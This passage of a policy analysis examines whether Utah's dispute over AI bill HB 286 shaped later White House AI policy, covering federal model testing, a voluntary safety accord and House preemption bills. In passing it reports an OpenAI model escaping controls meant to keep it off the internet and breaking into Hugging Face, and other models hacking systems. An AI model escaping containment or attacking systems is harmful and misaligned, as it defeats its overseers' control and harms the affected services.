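Utah's results do not show that Republicans there lost extra votes over AI. The state's new congressional map had made the 1st District strongly Democratic, so a Democratic victory there can be explained without AI.

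The new map cannot explain losses in the state legislature, which has its own districts. Cullimore lost his seat, while Fiefia appears to have done better than his party in at least part of his area. A backlash over HB 286 could produce that pattern, but so could a bad year for Republicans in which Fiefia was personally popular. Neither Cullimore nor the Democrat who beat him attributed the result to AI.

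Two races are too few to settle whether concern about AI decided votes. A proper test would compare each Utah district's swing toward Democrats with the swing in similar Republican districts in other states. Even an unusually large swing would be hard to attribute to the memo, because Utah voters had also spent much of the year arguing about the Stratos data center.

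## What the White House did afterwards

The White House changed its approach to AI between March and December 2026, but it kept trying to stop states from regulating AI developers. It missed its own deadline for listing objectionable state laws, arranged to test powerful models before their release, and persuaded six companies to accept outside audits. No official or reporter appears to have attributed any of these steps to the dispute over HB 286, and a series of security failures at the AI companies explains the largest changes much better.

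### The missing list of "onerous" laws

Trump's December order gave the commerce secretary until 11 March to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. In the first week of March, Axios expected the list within days and thought the most likely first targets were California's and New York's laws on frontier AI developers. The only state law Trump had named in the order was Colorado's. HB 286 could not have appeared on the list because it never became law.

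The Commerce Department missed the deadline. It still had not published the list on 22 June, according to a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) by Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group. The delay held up other parts of the order. The department had not issued its notice making states with such laws ineligible for broadband money, and the Federal Communications Commission was waiting for the list before considering a federal disclosure standard.

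The Commerce Department's delay in publishing its list may have had nothing to do with Utah. The Federal Trade Commission also missed its deadline, for a statement on how federal consumer protection law applies to AI, and Utah's Republicans had less reason to defend the likeliest targets, which were laws in Democratic states. Still, dozens of Republican state legislators had complained to Trump about federal pressure eight days before the Commerce Department's deadline, and holding back the list would have been an easy way to calm them.

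Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later, WLF reports. Colorado's legislators then moved to replace the law with a narrower one. AP still reported in June that there was no indication the administration had sued a state, possibly because the department had joined a company's lawsuit rather than starting its own.

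Two months after the Utah memo, the administration was still willing to fight a state over AI, this time Democratic-run Colorado. Trump had singled out Colorado in December, before the Utah dispute began, so the choice may not mean that the dispute had made officials wary of quarrels within their own party.

### The spring framework

On 20 March, the White House released a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, in which it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". AP reported that the administration would let states keep some rules protecting children and copyrighted material.

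This was mostly a return to an earlier position, though it looks like a concession to the White House's critics on child safety because it came five weeks after the memo. Trump had already promised in December that the proposal to Congress would spare child-safety laws. The memo departed from that position by rejecting all of HB 286, including its child protection plan.

The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws had also given the White House a reason to compromise that was unrelated to Utah. Anyone drafting a second attempt would have looked for popular laws to exempt, and child-safety laws were an obvious choice.

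WLF describes the framework as part of a change in strategy, in which the administration turned to Congress because its other methods were too slow. Lawsuits can challenge only one state law at a time, and the government has to prove each one unlawful, whereas Congress can override many at once. WLF's account would help explain why the list of onerous laws mattered less by the summer.

### Sacks loses his post but keeps a voice

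David Sacks, whom Utah's campaigners blamed for the memo, reached the limit on his days of service and stopped being AI czar six days after the framework came out. Bose reported for Reuters that Sacks would continue to promote the framework.

The column *How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House* (2026) says instead that he was "pushed out", and points out that he lost the right to review sensitive information and to speak for the White House. Both accounts may be true, since the limit was real but a president determined to keep him in charge could have looked for another arrangement.

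In September, Sacks complained on a podcast that some groups were creating "a very negative perception of AI" to win support for regulation, and Axios was still calling him a Trump AI adviser at the end of the month. But he no longer held the office that the December order had given a say in lawsuits and federal grants. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the new AI czar (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Clayton was to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, whose members included Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

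Replacing a technology investor with an intelligence chief suggests Trump had come to see AI more as a security problem. If he had wanted to reassure parents or Republican legislators, he would probably have chosen someone else.

### Federal testing of new models

That concern with security had been growing since the spring. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government examine early versions of their models before releasing them. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead the tests.

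In June, Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

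Four months after calling HB 286 contrary to its AI agenda, the administration was interfering with AI companies far more than Fiefia had proposed. His bill would not have let Utah stop a company from releasing a model.

The federal system also lacked the openness that was the main point of HB 286. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, complained that "almost nobody" knew what the testing framework contained. The group Protect Democracy had sued for the records, but he wrote that the 132 pages it received revealed little. Under HB 286, the public could have read a company's safety plan, except for the parts the company was allowed to redact.

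*How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House* gives three reasons for the change in White House policy by May, and Utah is not one of them. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed national security officials, who feared that adversaries could use American AI to attack American targets. Other countries were writing AI rules that might harm American interests. And Sacks had left, so the industry had one less way to reach Trump.

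### From "hoax" to a voluntary accord

On September 14, Trump was still dismissing some fears about AI. He posted that the people who say AI will destroy the world, and that data centers are bad for neighborhoods, had made the same kind of prediction about climate change. "That HOAX never worked out for them", he added, and now they were "on to the next one". Three leading AI companies had called for slower development the weekend before, according to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (Mondeaux, 2026). Trump was responding to people who feared for humanity or disliked data centers, so the post is weak evidence of his attitude to parents who worry about chatbots.

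Other Republicans were moving away from his position. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that Congress could "put guardrails around" the more consequential threats without harming America's lead. Gehrke reported that Governor Cox and other Republican governors had joined Democratic governors in urging the federal government to act. But nearly all the AI proposals in Congress had stalled.

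On 29 September, two weeks after the post, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, how well it is aligned with its developer's intentions, and whether it poses cyber, biological or chemical risks. Companies should also keep models from hacking other systems.
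2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the other three.

The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord does say that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to write common standards. Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were not new to the companies. Existing safeguards had not always worked. An OpenAI model had escaped the controls meant to keep it off the internet before it broke into Hugging Face.

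In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) presents the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership.

In early November, around the time of the midterms, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The remarks are consistent if he meant guardrails that companies adopt voluntarily. He may also have been thinking of foreign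 rules in the second. Either way, losing both chambers of Congress had not persuaded him to support binding rules.

The White House added deadlines on 3 December, when it announced that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A company that misses a deadline will be easier to criticize, but the White House has announced no legal penalty.

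### HB 286 compared with the accord and the FRONTIER Act

Congress was also considering duties for the same companies. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, with cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements, which would vary with the size of the developer.

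The table compares HB 286's duties with the accord and the FRONTIER Act. The last column is an inference based on the federal bill, which would reportedly bar state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but has an exception for laws protecting minors.

| Duty in HB 286 | White House accord | FRONTIER Act | Could Utah keep its own rule under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
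| Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks | Internal controls, with no duty to publish them | Risk-management framework | No |
| Publish and follow a child protection plan | Nothing comparable | Nothing comparable listed | Probably |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments before release | Nothing comparable | Model cards (documents describing a model) and continuing assessments | Only for risks to children, if at all |
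| Report safety incidents to the state | Reports to a committee of the company's board | Incident reporting | Only for harm to children, if at all |
| Explain how the company uses outside evaluators | Independent audit or evaluation | Independent audits | No |
| Give employees a channel for concerns and protect them from retaliation | Nothing comparable | Nothing comparable listed | Possibly |

The accord is stricter than HB 286 about outside checks. The bill would have let a company report that it made little use of outside evaluators, whereas the accord's signatories agreed to have an independent evaluator. They also promised a board committee, which HB 286 did not require. On almost everything else the accord is weaker. It does not require companies to tell the public anything, allow Utah's attorney general to fine them, or give employees who suffer retaliation a right to sue.

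The accord's four layers deal with how companies control powerful models, which is the half of HB 286 that Utah's leaders had said went too far. Its biggest omission is child safety. If the White House had believed that opposing a child-safety bill had lost it votes, it would have had good reason to add a promise about chatbots and minors, and the companies would probably have agreed to a mild one.

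### What the House bills would leave to Utah

Obernolte's first proposal was broader. On 4 June, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

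According to WLF, states could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary consumer protection, and laws on how companies deploy, distribute or offer AI products under the draft. Kirk Cullimore, the Utah Senate's majority leader, had drawn a similar distinction between developing AI and using it.

Parts of HB 286 would have fallen on each side of that line. The draft would almost certainly block Utah's rules on catastrophic risks, because they applied to companies that had trained very large models. The child protection plan has a better chance of surviving, because it concerned chatbots that minors were likely to use. A company could still argue that Utah was regulating development, because the plan applied only to frontier developers and required assessments before a new model's release. Utah could weaken that argument by applying the rule to all large chatbot providers.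 The draft could also block the whistleblower rules, because they were written for AI developers, not employers in general.

The FRONTIER Act would be safer for the child protection plan because it has an explicit exception for minors. It may also leave more room for whistleblower rules, which are not among the subjects that states would reportedly lose the power to regulate. But the exception would not cover HB 286's plans for addressing weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control just because the same bill also protects children.

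Neither proposal had become law by early December. The Great American AI Act drew objections in June. A safety group said in Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and a House commission on AI called it unfit to be "the basis for productive dialogue". Anthropic wanted any ambiguity about preemption resolved in the states' favor. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft of the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

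The FRONTIER Act then moved slowly. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in late August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a September committee session on the bill and wanted to add rules for containing models after the Hugging Face incident. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January, the bill will expire and supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

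These proposals do suggest that supporters of preemption had to concede more over time. In December 2025 Trump had offered to exempt child-safety laws from preemption. By June, Obernolte was offering a three-year limit and leaving states most laws on how companies offer and use AI. But he made those concessions to attract Democrats after the Senate's 99–1 vote, and nothing links them to HB 286. Other members were trying different compromises. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had drafted a bill in March that would override only state laws that conflicted with it.

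### Whether Utah explains any of it

The White House became more willing to supervise AI companies itself, but not to let states do so. HB 286 raised both issues, but the memo's purpose was to stop a state from acting. Federal testing and the voluntary accord could even strengthen the case for preemption, because officials can now argue that states don't need to act while the federal government is dealing with the danger.

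The security incidents best fit the timing and content of the changes. The testing agreements followed alarm about Mythos. The signatories of the September accord promised to stop models from hacking other systems after three of them had disclosed such cases. Governors and the companies themselves also increased their pressure just before the accord. Cox was one of those governors, but he cited the attacks on Hugging Face, not the failure of Fiefia's bill.

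The midterm defeat came too late to explain most of what happened. Fear of losing may have influenced Trump in September, when the elections were less than 50 days away, but Republicans had much more reason to worry about data centers and the cost of living than about HB 286. The December deadlines came after the defeat, but they implemented an agreement that the companies had signed five weeks before the defeat.

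By April, White House officials were willing to suggest amendments in Tennessee. Of the White House's later actions, this is still the most likely to have been a response to Utah, though the March framework may explain it too.

Officials rarely admit political mistakes, so their silence proves little. The lack of press reports of regret is more informative. Axios had quoted anonymous sources on the pressure in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, and would have had good reason to report that the White House regretted it, but its account of the September accord did not mention Utah.
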